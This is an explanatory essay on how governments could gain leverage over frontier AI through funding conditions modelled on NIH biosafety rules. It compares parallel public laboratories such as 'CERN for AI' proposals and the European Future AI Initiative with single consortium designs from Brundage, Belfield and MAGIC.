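# Public frontier AI projects as a source of government leverage

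## How do funding conditions give a government influence, and why does frontier AI escape them?

A public frontier AI project aims to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of its time and is owned, directed or mainly funded by one or more governments. Companies now build nearly all such models, using investors' money and their own income. Some proposals for a public alternative are modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund jointly. Others are modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme in which the United States built the first atomic bombs. Advocates want several things from such a project, including leverage, which is a government's ability to change what an AI developer does, by whatever means.

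Governments have long had leverage over research because they pay for so much of it. A funding condition is a rule that a recipient accepts in return for public money, and the funder can enforce it by withdrawing the money. The government usually doesn't need a new criminal law or inspectors with a right of entry, because the recipient agrees to the condition by taking the grant.

### The NIH Guidelines

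The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, first issued safety rules about fifty years ago for research on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of genetic material into molecules that can replicate in a living cell. The current edition, *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* (NIH, 2024), also covers synthetic genetic material. It applies to all such research at any US institution that receives any NIH support for research of this kind.

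The rule gets most of its strength from covering the whole institution. If one biologist at a university has an NIH grant for work with recombinant viruses, a colleague who does similar work with a private foundation's money and has never applied to NIH must also follow the Guidelines. This is because the university has promised, as a condition of the grant, that all its recombinant research will comply "irrespective of the source of funding". NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, a section of the agency's grant terms, includes the same requirement. Abroad, the rule covers only the projects that NIH supports and human trials of materials developed with NIH funds.

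A university in this position must set up an Institutional Biosafety Committee of at least five people, two of whom must have no other tie to the university and must represent the surrounding community. Members may not help approve a project that they work on or have a direct financial interest in. The university must also train its staff and appoint a biological safety officer if it runs high-containment laboratories, grows cultures of more than ten litres, or works with gene drives (genetic elements that spread through a population faster than ordinary inheritance allows).

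More hazardous experiments need more permission. NIH exempts some work entirely. For other work, scientists need only notify the committee when they begin, and for a more hazardous class they must wait for its approval. A few experiments, such as cloning the genes for extremely potent toxins, also need NIH's approval. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, NIH's overview of its current rules, institutions must report significant problems, violations and accidents within thirty days, and a possible exposure in a high-containment laboratory immediately.

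Suppose the biologist with the foundation's money starts a hazardous experiment without the committee's approval. NIH doesn't fund that experiment, so it has no money to withdraw, but it can suspend, limit or end its funding of the university's other recombinant research, or require its prior approval for any or all recombinant projects there. Colleagues who did nothing wrong would bear the loss, which gives them and the university's administrators a reason to watch the biologist more closely than NIH could.

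These conditions do not apply to a biotechnology company that has no NIH support for such research. NIH encourages the company to follow the same standards and has tried to make that easy. The company may mark what it submits as a trade secret, and it may ask beforehand whether NIH would have to release the material under freedom-of-information law. NIH also relaxes its conflict-of-interest rule for voluntary committees, so a member with a direct financial interest in a project may help approve it if they do not work on it. If the company ignores the Guidelines, NIH cannot penalize it under them. Other law may still bind the company, such as the federal workplace-safety regulation that covers laboratory staff who handle HIV, but that is ordinary regulation based on statute.

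NIH has been tightening these rules and intends to replace them. In June 2025 it began publishing the membership of every registered committee, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, the newsletter of a federation of US biology societies. Institutions must now also post the minutes of their committee meetings online. In August 2026 the agency published a draft successor to the Guidelines, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026). The current rules apply to institutions that receive NIH support for recombinant or synthetic work. Under the draft, an institution that received *any* NIH funding would have to follow the rules in all its biomedical laboratory research with biohazards, including natural pathogens and toxins. No such research could proceed until NIH had approved a written assurance from the institution, valid for up to four years, and NIH could count a breach against the institution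 in later funding decisions.

The draft also relaxes some requirements. A comparison of the old and new rules by NIH (2026) lists several lower-risk kinds of experiment that a single committee member could approve. Minor incidents would no longer go to NIH, though institutions would have to publish every report. Comments closed on October 19, 2026. In a presentation that June, NIH (2026) said it planned to publish the final policy in the autumn. Under the draft, the policy would take effect six months after publication, so on that schedule the existing Guidelines govern until at least April 2027. The draft changes nothing for a company without NIH money, but NIH asked commenters how it might encourage such institutions to comply voluntarily, which suggests that it regards the gap as real.

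US policy on the most dangerous biology research also stops where federal funding stops. In May 2025 the White House's executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) called for a strategy on research without federal funding, and for a legislative proposal wherever the government lacked authority. Earlier policies had left such research out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which followed more than a year after the order, bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a biological agent more harmful in one of seven listed ways and could have serious consequences for society.

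The July 2026 policy applies in full to institutions that take federal life-sciences money. They must report even their privately funded work of this kind every year, and failing to recognise and report a forbidden result can lead to up to five years' ineligibility for funds. But according to a footnote, stopping such research at every US institution would take further legislation, and privately funded work is left to a working group. The government "strongly encourages" institutions without federal funds to adopt equivalent oversight and warns that refusing may affect their later eligibility for grants and contracts, which is a threat only to institutions that expect to want them.

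### What makes the lever work

A funding condition works when the recipient needs the money, the funder can see the work, and withdrawal hurts. A little notation helps to show how these fit together. Let *V* be what the public money is worth to the recipient, over and above the next-best source, and let *c* be the cost of obeying the rule: staff time, delay, experiments forgone. The recipient signs only if

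*V* > *c*.

Once it has signed, and leaving conscience and reputation aside, it obeys only if

*p* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the probability that the funder learns of a breach and acts on it, and *L* is what the recipient then loses.

The NIH Guidelines affect every term. Extending the rules to the whole institution raises *c*, since the university must now supervise work that NIH does not fund. It also raises *L*, because NIH can suspend its support for an entire field of research at the university, which may be worth many times any one scientist's grant. This is probably why the design works, since a rule that covered the whole institution but put only one grant at stake would be easy to refuse or break.

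The weak term is *p*, because NIH learns of most breaches from the institution that committed them or from whoever chooses to complain. Public minutes and community members on the committee help somewhat. The July 2026 policy goes further for the research it covers, since an independent review body may audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work is not of the dangerous kind.

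As for *L*, NIH terminated more than 2,500 grants and at least $3.2 billion in funding between March and June 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research*. These terminations make the threat of withdrawal credible, but they were part of a wider upheaval in federal research funding and had no stated connection with biosafety, so they are weak evidence of how readily NIH would punish a laboratory for an unsafe experiment. Federal judges also ordered some of the cuts reversed, and recipients who might win in court have less to fear.

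Monitoring and penalties don't matter if *V* is small, because a recipient with other money on equally good terms would decline the grant and its rules. But few university biologists could replace funding from NIH, which describes itself as the world's largest public funder of biomedical research.

### Where the money for frontier AI comes from

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A general-purpose model can write, program, and answer questions across many subjects, whereas older systems did a single job, such as recognising faces. The model is a very large collection of numbers, called *model weights*, with a comparatively short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. In *training*, developers start with roughly random weights and feed the model enormous quantities of text and other data. At each of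 a vast number of steps, software measures how far the model's prediction of the next fragment was from the real one and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Further rounds then adjust the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Anyone who copies the finished weights has the model without having paid to train it.

Training consumes *compute*, the processing power of specialised chips, which developers measure in chips, chip-hours or arithmetic operations. Running the finished model for users consumes more. The chips sit in data centres that cost billions of dollars each, and this expense is a large part of why companies rather than universities now build frontier models.

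The largest technology companies are building those data centres quickly. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of the companies' announcements, puts the combined 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. Amazon alone expects to spend $220 billion. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, which adds Oracle and uses the companies' filings with the US securities regulator, reports that the five companies spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in the latest quarter, or about $2.5 billion a day, up from $105.8 billion in the same quarter a year earlier.

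The full-year totals are the companies' own forecasts, and quarterly accounts in the United States are unaudited. Capital spending is also a poor measure of frontier AI research, because it includes ordinary cloud computing and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. Most of the four companies' latest quarterly spending did go on chips and server sites, according to Financial Times figures relayed by Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Some of the capacity serves outside customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers of frontier models that rent much of their compute. Both depend on investors' money and sales. Their reported revenue figures are mostly unaudited annualised rates (a recent month multiplied by twelve) that come from the companies or from unnamed sources in the press. The larger companies' filings are therefore a more reliable guide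 to scale.

No public research agency spends on AI at anything like this rate. A government that set aside $5 billion a year for AI research would match two days of the five companies' spending. NIH cancelled $3.2 billion in funding in 2025, enough to disrupt laboratories across the country, but the five companies spend that much in about thirty hours. A $1 billion grant, enormous by the standards of academic computer science, would add only 0.6 per cent to the $170 billion that Microsoft expects to invest this year. It is hard to see why Microsoft would accept such a grant if it had to delay releasing a new model by some months in return.

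These companies do need outside money, and lately they have needed more of it. The five in the PYMNTS count spent $31.8 billion more in the quarter than their operations generated, and only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash. Finance.ua reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, has planned to sell $85 billion of securities and that Meta has announced $95 billion of its own. Investors are growing uneasy. In a November Bank of America survey cited by PYMNTS, 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one of the big data-centre builders to announce a spending cut within six months. If private capital became scarce, *V* would rise, and a government with money to offer might find companies far more willing to listen. So far it has not become scarce enough for that, and the investors who buy these securities want a return and do not require a biosafety committee or its equivalent.

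Funding conditions still reach some AI research. University groups depend on public grants much as biologists do, and a research agency could already write safety rules into those grants. The rules would bind the groups that train smaller models, but the developers of the largest models could choose whether to follow them, as a biotechnology company may under the NIH Guidelines. The agency also wouldn't see those developers' work, since NIH receives reports and minutes as a condition of its grants.

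A legislature can regulate private developers directly, as it regulates banks or aircraft makers. Advocates of a public project are interested in an alternative that relies on funding conditions, as grants do. If the state cannot attach conditions to private money, it could pay for frontier AI itself and set the safety rules as the owner or main funder. It could do this through a new laboratory that works alongside the companies or a single project that absorbs them.

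## What would a new public laboratory alongside the private ones be?

A parallel laboratory is a public project that works alongside private developers, which carry on as before, so the government would not have to buy or merge any company. It would hire researchers, supply them with compute and decide, as owner, what they may build and what tests a model must pass before anyone outside can use it. Many proposals for such a laboratory are called "CERN for AI", although they copy different parts of CERN and some copy very little.

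### What CERN is

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954 for fundamental research "on a scale beyond the means of any single country", as the London think tank Chatham House puts it. The member states jointly fund and own its particle accelerators. The largest occupies a 27-kilometre ring-shaped tunnel under the French–Swiss border, and physicists from universities around the world run experiments on it. CERN's founding convention bars the laboratory from military work and requires it to make its results public.

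Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* lists the attributes that the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe (CAIRNE), a network of AI researchers, thinks made CERN succeed. According to the list, the founding treaty binds the member states to fund CERN for the long term, so its projects can outlast any one government by decades. No company, single country or EU institution controls CERN directly, and it takes only public money, to keep private interests out of its decisions. Each member state appoints one scientific and one political delegate to the governing body.

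This gives the member states very strong leverage over the laboratory. They don't need funding conditions like NIH's, because they own its machines and appoint the people who govern it. A physicist who dislikes CERN's rules cannot take the experiment to a company, since no company operates a comparable accelerator, but an AI researcher has several companies to choose from. CERN can also publish its measurements safely, whereas an AI laboratory that published its model weights could no longer control who used them or for what. The AI proposals depart from the CERN model partly for these reasons.

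### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

*Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025), from the American policy institute RAND, reviews CERN's history and the proposals that invoke it. It distinguishes five concepts of a CERN for AI and finds no consistent opinion on the form, function or purpose of such a body. It proposes to assess the concepts with Porter's five forces, a business strategy tool that examines an organisation's rivals, possible new entrants, substitutes for its product, and the bargaining power of its suppliers and customers. Most of these forces seldom concern a particle physics laboratory, but all of them would concern a public AI laboratory, because it would buy chips from the same few suppliers as the private developers and build models that might compete with theirs.

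The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, has also catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the label. This account of the catalogue comes from *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, or more exactly from a reply below it that its writer describes as composed with the AI model Claude, so the details are less secure than RAND's. In that account, people use the name for four things:

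- a publicly funded counterweight to the commercial laboratories;
- an international safety institute that tests models;
- a way to make Europe competitive in compute;
- a joint project that builds frontier models itself.

LAION, a non-profit group that builds open AI datasets and models, was proposing the counterweight. Open Future's *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* describes LAION's proposal as a call for publicly funded alternatives to commercial AI, with a public-interest mission and oversight by democratically elected institutions. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage uses the same label for merging the existing frontier efforts into one project, which would leave no private laboratories for a public one to work alongside.

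Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has compared two different kinds of project to CERN. In July 2024 she proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. The following year she called a partnership to build "gigafactories" (data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each) "akin to a CERN for AI", according to Evertiq's *EU to mobilise €200 billion for AI development* (2025). Scientists and companies would use a gigafactory to train their own models. Its owners could decide who uses the chips, and on what terms, but they would not be developing AI themselves.

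In a 2023 project for a course on AI governance, Darryl Wright complained that it was unclear whether the proposals aimed at safety or capability. The choice affects what a government has to provide. An institute that tests other developers' models mainly needs access to them, either by permission or by law, and could do useful work with comparatively few chips. A laboratory that builds frontier models can work without anyone's permission, but needs researchers and a larger supply of chips.

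### The Centre for Future Generations' design

The most detailed design for a laboratory that builds its own models comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. Its September press release, *How the “CERN for AI” idea could become Europe’s path* (2024), presented the first of two reports as a way to make von der Leyen's proposal succeed.

*CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, lists nine features the laboratory should have. Its core mission would be trustworthy AI, and because nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, it would pursue several lines of research at once. It would need enough compute to compete, which is why its budget would be €30–35 billion over three years. It would also need leaders who can recruit quickly, a governance structure that combines fast decisions with democratic oversight, and several levels of security. Companies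 could build on its foundational research and, after rigorous screening, contribute money. The researchers would work in a single talent hub, while the chips would sit in one to five separate compute hubs. The laboratory would be open to partnerships with like-minded countries outside the EU, and would have a scheme for sharing the benefits among the governments and businesses that take part.

The split between people and chips is practical because researchers can use a distant data centre over a network, but they exchange ideas more easily in one building. In a later submission to the Commission, the Centre for Future Generations adds that some advances in AI could be used for harm as well as good, and that a concentrated site makes it easier to enforce strict security and give people different levels of access.

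*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) turns these principles into a design for an organisation. The design borrows partly from DARPA (originally ARPA), the US defence research agency, which gives programme managers money and wide freedom to pay outside teams to work on a defined problem. In the European version, programme directors would fund universities and companies the same way, and the laboratory would also employ its own research teams.

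Suppose a programme director thinks a new way of inspecting a model's internal workings could reveal when its answers are unreliable. The director could pay several university groups to develop the method on small models. If it looked promising, the in-house teams could try it on a model too expensive for a university to train and too sensitive to send to one. Petropoulos and colleagues consider close in-house collaboration essential for security and for exchanging ideas quickly.

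They divide the work into four areas. Fundamental research would cover reliability and interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs). The other three would scale promising approaches up into advanced systems, develop applications for pressing social problems, and improve AI hardware. One institution could therefore take a safety method from theory to a large working model, which university groups can rarely do because they lack compute.

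A board of member states' representatives would have ultimate control of the laboratory. Two independent expert boards, one for the mission and one for scaling and deployment, would check the laboratory's work against its aims and give their feedback publicly. The founding members would be EU and European Economic Area states, with trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Later members could join at different tiers, so that a country could take part without seeing the most sensitive technology.

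Petropoulos and colleagues prefer an EU Joint Undertaking as the legal form, a body the EU creates under its treaties to carry out research with partners. A legal analysis they commissioned from The Good Lobby, a non-profit, found that this form would make the laboratory accountable and give it enough flexibility to operate like a start-up. EuroHPC, which runs Europe's shared supercomputers, already has this form. But the Commission represents the EU in such bodies, and CAIRNE attributes CERN's success partly to its independence from the Commission.

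The design departs from CERN in other ways too. Private partners would contribute to the core budget, and the laboratory would earn money by licensing technology and renting out compute. It would publish its work where that was responsible but keep some of it secret when security required. Juijn and colleagues also want it to help Europe respond to external threats in fields such as cyberwarfare, whereas CERN excludes military work. The design mainly keeps CERN's pooling of resources by states, its concentration of talent and the states' control over the institution.

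Petropoulos and colleagues thought this laboratory could influence other developers through a good idea about reliability, rather than by outspending American companies. They were writing just after OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a venture to invest $100 billion in US data centres, and they warned against defeatism. Their main example was DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had succeeded with comparatively modest resources. They also argued that a newcomer could have influence because the field was changing its methods. Developers were making less of their progress by training models to imitate human text, and more through reinforcement learning, in which software rewards a model's successful attempts at a task, and by letting a finished model do more computation before it answers.

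This is a reasonable argument for choosing research that the companies neglect, but it doesn't remove the need for scale. The newer methods also use compute, and the 2024 report itself treats scale as probably necessary. The companies also continue to spend heavily. Petropoulos and colleagues cite Microsoft's plan to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025, and its plan for 2026 is more than twice as large.

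Supporters and critics of the design disagree most sharply about what is holding safety back. Juijn and colleagues regard safe and reliable frontier AI as an unsolved scientific problem, and say the EU cannot rely on foreign, profit-driven companies or on regulation alone to solve it. Petropoulos and colleagues add that OpenAI has admitted that current safety techniques will not scale to much more powerful systems. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* holds that safety suffers mainly from a lack of enforcement and political will, and concludes that a new laboratory two or three model generations behind the leaders would do little good.

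Both diagnoses could be partly right. A company cannot adopt a safety method that nobody has invented, and it may not use an expensive one unless a rule requires it. The essay gives no evidence for its estimate of two or three generations, but even if the estimate is correct, it matters more for some research than for other research. A laboratory could use last year's models to study how to inspect a model's workings, though it might miss problems that appear only in the newest models.

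### The science advisers' smaller plan

In 2024, the Commission's scientific advisers proposed a more modest plan, a European Distributed Institute for AI in Science (EDIRAS) that would help academic researchers use AI in their own fields, such as chemistry or medicine. As its name indicates, the institute would be a network of facilities across Europe. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Towards a European large scale initiative on artificial intelligence* lists this "CERN for AI in Science" beside a larger "AI moonshot" that CAIRNE had long advocated.

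Holger Hoos, an AI researcher and a leading figure in CAIRNE, criticized the network. He told Science|Business that any moonshot needs a visible focal point, and he asked for a new central facility with supercomputers reserved for AI. He feared that governments could set up a distributed institute at almost no cost by renaming ineffective projects they already had. Nicole Grobert, who chaired the advisers, acknowledged that EDIRAS would include existing facilities but said it would also invest heavily in new ones. Kimmo Koski, the head of Finland's national computing centre, saw an advantage in one European system that offers different resources for different needs. A Commission source gave a political reason for the network, saying that AI is so sensitive that member states would struggle to agree on one location.

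The plan would have done little to give governments leverage over frontier AI. Its users would have been academics, whom governments can already reach through ordinary grants. A chemist who uses AI to search for new materials has no influence on how a company trains its next general-purpose model. But it would have cost far less than the Centre's laboratory, and it addressed a real shortage of compute among university scientists.

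The Commission has since set up a scheme with a similar purpose, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE). The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* reports that companies and foundations can pledge models, computing time, data, training or money to European researchers. Google DeepMind and the French developer Mistral were among the first to pledge. Mistral is also working with CERN itself on a large AI model for physics. The Commission asks donors to show support for science beyond their direct commercial interests and reviews the pledges every year. Because the companies are the donors, the Commission has nothing to withhold if it dislikes how they build their models.

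The Centre for Future Generations had urged the Commission to give RAISE a central hub that would have in-house teams working on trustworthy general-purpose AI and coordinate a wider network. Earlier, Pataki and Reddel had warned in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that the longer the EU waited, the more expensive it would be to catch up with the United States and China.

### The European Future AI Initiative

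On December 2, 2026, seven EU states (Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland) launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris. The French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), describes a plan to combine public computing capacity with private investment in a new research laboratory. The European Commission supports the initiative.

The founders plan two legal bodies, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*. The states would first form a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form that lets several EU countries own and run digital facilities together. The consortium would hold the public computing capacity and be the shareholder of the laboratory, a non-profit European company. The company would hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the compute among them. Neither body exists yet.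 Each country must complete its own procedures before joining the consortium, and other states may also join.

An advisory committee will help choose the laboratory's leaders, its first scientific priorities and the rules for allocating public resources. Its members include Bernhard Schölkopf, a machine-learning researcher in Germany's Max Planck network, and Menna El-Assady of ETH Zurich. The researchers and entrepreneurs on the committee serve in a personal capacity.

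The French presidency values the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners have pledged €800 million over five years, partly as computing time and engineering support, but the launch statement did not specify how much is cash. The founding partners include AMD, an American chip designer, and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group Schwarz. Libnanews attributes the €800 million to the private partners as a whole, while Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* attributes more than €800 million to AMD and Schwarz Digits alone.

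The governments' main contribution would be time on public supercomputers. They are studying an allocation of 100 million graphics-processor hours a year for five years, about what 11,400 chips would supply running continuously. The launch statement did not specify which countries or sites would provide the hours. The type and location of the chips both matter. A large training run needs thousands of chips connected at high speed, so the same number of hours scattered over several sites would be much less useful for it.

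Unless the total is well above €1 billion, private partners will supply most of the resources. CERN avoids depending on such partners by taking only public money. AMD also has an ordinary commercial interest in researchers learning to use its processors. None of this makes the partners' influence improper, but they could largely shut down a laboratory that the states own, which would weaken the states' bargaining position if they wanted rules that the partners dislike.

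EFAI may not work on frontier AI at all, depending on what its directors choose. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes a laboratory for frontier models that would reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese providers. The other accounts describe broader, more exploratory research aims, including new learning methods, simulation, tools for scientific discovery, and models of the physical world that predict how a scene will change after an action. Super Express presents these as a way past the limits of today's large language models. EFAI thus resembles the Centre's design in looking for methods that the leading companies may have neglected, but with a small fraction of the budget.

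The founders hope to begin operations in the second quarter of 2027 and to announce more contributors then. They have not yet chosen a director or decided which licences the laboratory will use to release its results, models and weights. They say they favour open science, but they also envisage start-ups commercialising some of the results, and a start-up's investors may want to keep its best model private.

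Neither Libnanews nor Super Express mentions any safety conditions, but the founders have not yet set up either body and could still include them. The company's statutes could require independent tests before it trains or releases a model above a certain capability. The consortium could also attach conditions to its computing time, much as NIH does with its grants.

The EU has already done something similar with another project. In June 2026 the Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build EUROPA, an openly available model with more than 400 billion parameters (Pala 2026, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*). The consortium receives up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year. In return, according to the newsletter AI Central (2026, *Sovereign Compute*), it had to commit to covering all 24 official EU languages, practising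 open science, giving the public broad access, and complying with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law.

These are funding conditions on a large AI model, with computing time in place of money, but they require little on safety. The AI Act already applies to private companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, and the language and access rules have purposes other than safety. The award also lasts only a year. Once the consortium has trained its model, the EU has no more of that computing time to withhold, and anyone may download the model.

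EFAI's member states would have more lasting control over their laboratory, because their ownership would not end when a grant did. They could add a safety rule after the laboratory opened, when they knew more about what it was building. They would still have to agree on the rule and avoid losing the private partners who would supply much of the laboratory's money and equipment.

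## What would a single government-led project be?

EFAI's member states could set safety rules for their own laboratory, but OpenAI or Google could ignore them. If a single project absorbed or replaced the leading private efforts, its rules would cover all frontier models. The companies would first have to stop building such models on their own, and proposals differ mainly in how governments would make that happen.

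### Merging by agreement

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI when he wrote his plan, wants a growing coalition of companies and countries to pool their resources in one civilian project. He argues that the best security engineer and the best safety researcher now each help only one developer, which may not be the one with the most capable model. Developers are also so closely matched that any of them could fall behind by pausing to test a model, while a project with a long lead could pause and stay ahead.

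The members would start by designing and building secure chips and data centres. If they pooled their best ideas before they could protect them, someone would probably steal the result. According to Brundage, today's AI data centres are either large and insecure or small and secure. Governments would have to push for safer chips, because a single company has little power to demand them from Nvidia, the leading designer, when all of Nvidia's customers want more chips than it can supply. At this stage, several companies could share a site where the government provides power and guards, while keeping their own chips separate.

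The companies would then work together on safety. Each would let its competitors' experts attack its models to find faults, and outside scientists, who now mostly have to use openly released models that are somewhat less capable, would get secure access to study how the most capable ones work. The companies would also combine their separate safety policies into one plan for building more capable models. Governments and the public would help decide how much risk to accept, for example whether the next level of capability justifies a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe.

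The members would wait until the third step to pool compute, engineers and trade secrets and build much more capable models. Brundage expects progress to speed up then, since each company has well under half of the relevant compute and knows only some of the useful methods. He considers this the most dangerous step. Finally, the project would share the benefits by giving people around the world remote access to its models, releasing weaker versions and publishing scientific results. He leaves open who would own and sell the project's inventions, and whether it would do any military work.

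He would like the United States to lead. Its closest intelligence allies would join early, along with Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which are essential to making chips. He hopes that every country will join eventually, and he doesn't think the members can put off the question of China for long. The project would protect its weights and perhaps some of its methods, but would otherwise work openly so that other countries don't see it as an attempt to race ahead of them. He also wants many people to share control of it. One possible model he mentions is Intelsat, a satellite network that many states once owned together. Randomly chosen people might make some decisions, because a country with a secret AI programme could otherwise vote to slow the joint project down while it caught up.

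Companies might agree to all this for fear of something worse, such as nationalisation, if the public came to see the industry as reckless. They might also want the revenue and prestige. Developing countries would want a guaranteed share of the benefits, and military rivals might hope to spend less on competing with each other. To get started, one company could commit 1 per cent of its compute, a second could match it, and the first could then raise its share to 3 per cent. The members could also sign contracts that take effect only once enough of them have signed.

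This approach suits compute better than trade secrets. A company can take its chips back if its partners drop out, but it cannot take back a method that its competitors have learned. The third step would therefore be risky for whichever company shared first, however gradual the earlier steps had been. The contracts would help, but somebody would have to judge whether each company had disclosed its best methods. The companies would probably also need special permission under antitrust law. Brundage concedes that the idea is far from ready for policymakers.

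### Controlling who can buy chips

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes a project that would rely less on goodwill. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), whose title refers to the nuclear inspectorate and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, sets out a partnership of the US government, allied democracies in Europe, East Asia and the Commonwealth, and the leading Western AI and chip companies. It would exclude China because the risk of espionage would be too high. Belfield thinks the F-35 fighter aircraft programme is a better model than CERN. The United States leads that programme, and its allies share the cost and receive access in tiers according to what they contribute. He acknowledges that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

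He argues for the partnership by comparing it with the two alternatives he thinks could afford frontier AI, the big technology companies and a purely national project. He ranks the partnership first on five of seven criteria: legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, peacefulness and resistance to misuse. A national project comes first on security, since a government can impose strict rules on staff and buildings. On feasibility, the companies come first, because they already exist, and the partnership comes last.

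The partnership ranks high largely because many people are involved. A president could decide alone and in secret to use a national project recklessly, but in a partnership he would first have to persuade allied governments and companies, which would want evidence. A rival state would therefore have less reason to fear a surprise attack.

The rankings are Belfield's own judgements, which he offers as a contribution to an unsettled debate. They seem to favour the partnership more than his account of its decision-making justifies. He expects the US government to make the final decisions and to notify or consult its allies. The allies could object or leave, but leaving would cut off their access to the models. If they stayed for that reason, the partnership might behave much like the national project, which he ranks last for resistance to misuse.

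The allies would have some bargaining power, because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that advanced chip factories depend on and Taiwan's TSMC runs the most important of those factories. The allies could in principle withhold access to both and build a project without the United States. Belfield considers this a poor second choice for them, partly because the East Asian allies rely on American protection against China.

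The partnership would start with a pilot. The governments would agree on its structure and funding, then order the next generation of AI chips in advance, since companies would already have bought the current one. They would use the chips to train one frontier model and test its safety thoroughly before, during and after training. People in the member countries could use the model over the internet, or through licensed companies that held a copy of the weights. If the pilot went well, the members would build a larger cluster and train a larger model, deciding every year or two whether to continue.

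Private developers would continue as before during those years. Chipmakers would then begin selling their most advanced chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else for a set period. A company such as Anthropic could still train smaller models, build on the partnership's models, or buy older chips once the partnership had finished with them, but it would have to join the partnership to work at the frontier. Belfield points out that this would not be a ban. It would have nearly the same effect as a ban on a company that wanted to remain independent, but it would be easier to enforce because so few firms make the chips.

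He expects companies to join for profit as well as for chips. He thinks outright nationalisation is unlikely, because buying the companies would cost trillions of dollars and seizing them would lead to long legal fights. Either way, the government would still need their willing help. He accepts that going from about four leading projects to one would concentrate power, but says rising costs are already pushing the industry that way. In a last phase, the partnership could share information about its training runs and safety tests with China, as nuclear powers have done under arms control treaties.

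### Banning everyone else

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes making private frontier development illegal and allowing only one institution in the world to develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can, although definitions vary.

Governments that signed the treaty would forbid anyone outside the consortium to train a model with more than a set amount of compute. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI used twenty times that much to train GPT-4, released earlier that year, so the limit would have stopped companies from training even models like those they already had. Companies could still build smaller systems that do one job, such as reading medical scans or detecting fraud.

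The process could begin with national bans in the United States and the few other countries that oversee most advanced development, and these bans might later grow into a treaty. Most AI companies rent their compute from cloud providers, which already track the size of their customers' jobs, so governments could require providers to refuse any job above the compute limit. Later, treaty members would register advanced chips and refuse to export them to countries that stayed outside the treaty or broke it. As researchers found ways to build capable models with less compute, members would have to lower the limit. The rules would then cover more data centres, including smaller ones that are harder to monitor, and Hausenloy and colleagues admit that the method might eventually stop working.

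The consortium's researchers would first try to match existing models using designs they could prove safe. They would then gradually make those designs more capable, stopping if they could no longer prove them safe. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little evidence so far for such designs, and that the safer ones may be less capable. A company that sold them would lose customers to less careful competitors, so the consortium must have no competitors. *Taking control* (2023), another description of MAGIC, similarly relies on a global cap on compute to keep the consortium out of a race.

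MAGIC would be much more secretive than Brundage's project. Its computers would not be connected to the internet. Its scientists would work in separate groups, undergo background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and face prison for revealing secrets. They would also promise not to do similar work after leaving. The site would be in a neutral country, possibly Singapore.

Any state could join, and members would share the consortium's scientific discoveries and eventually its economic gains. This is a good offer for a small country with no frontier developer, which now has almost no say in how anyone builds these models. But most members would have to enforce the ban without seeing the most sensitive research. The offer is much worse for the United States, whose companies would have to give up their lead to an institution that China might help to sponsor. Hausenloy and colleagues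 expressly leave political feasibility aside, so they do not answer this objection in detail.

### A coalition without the United States

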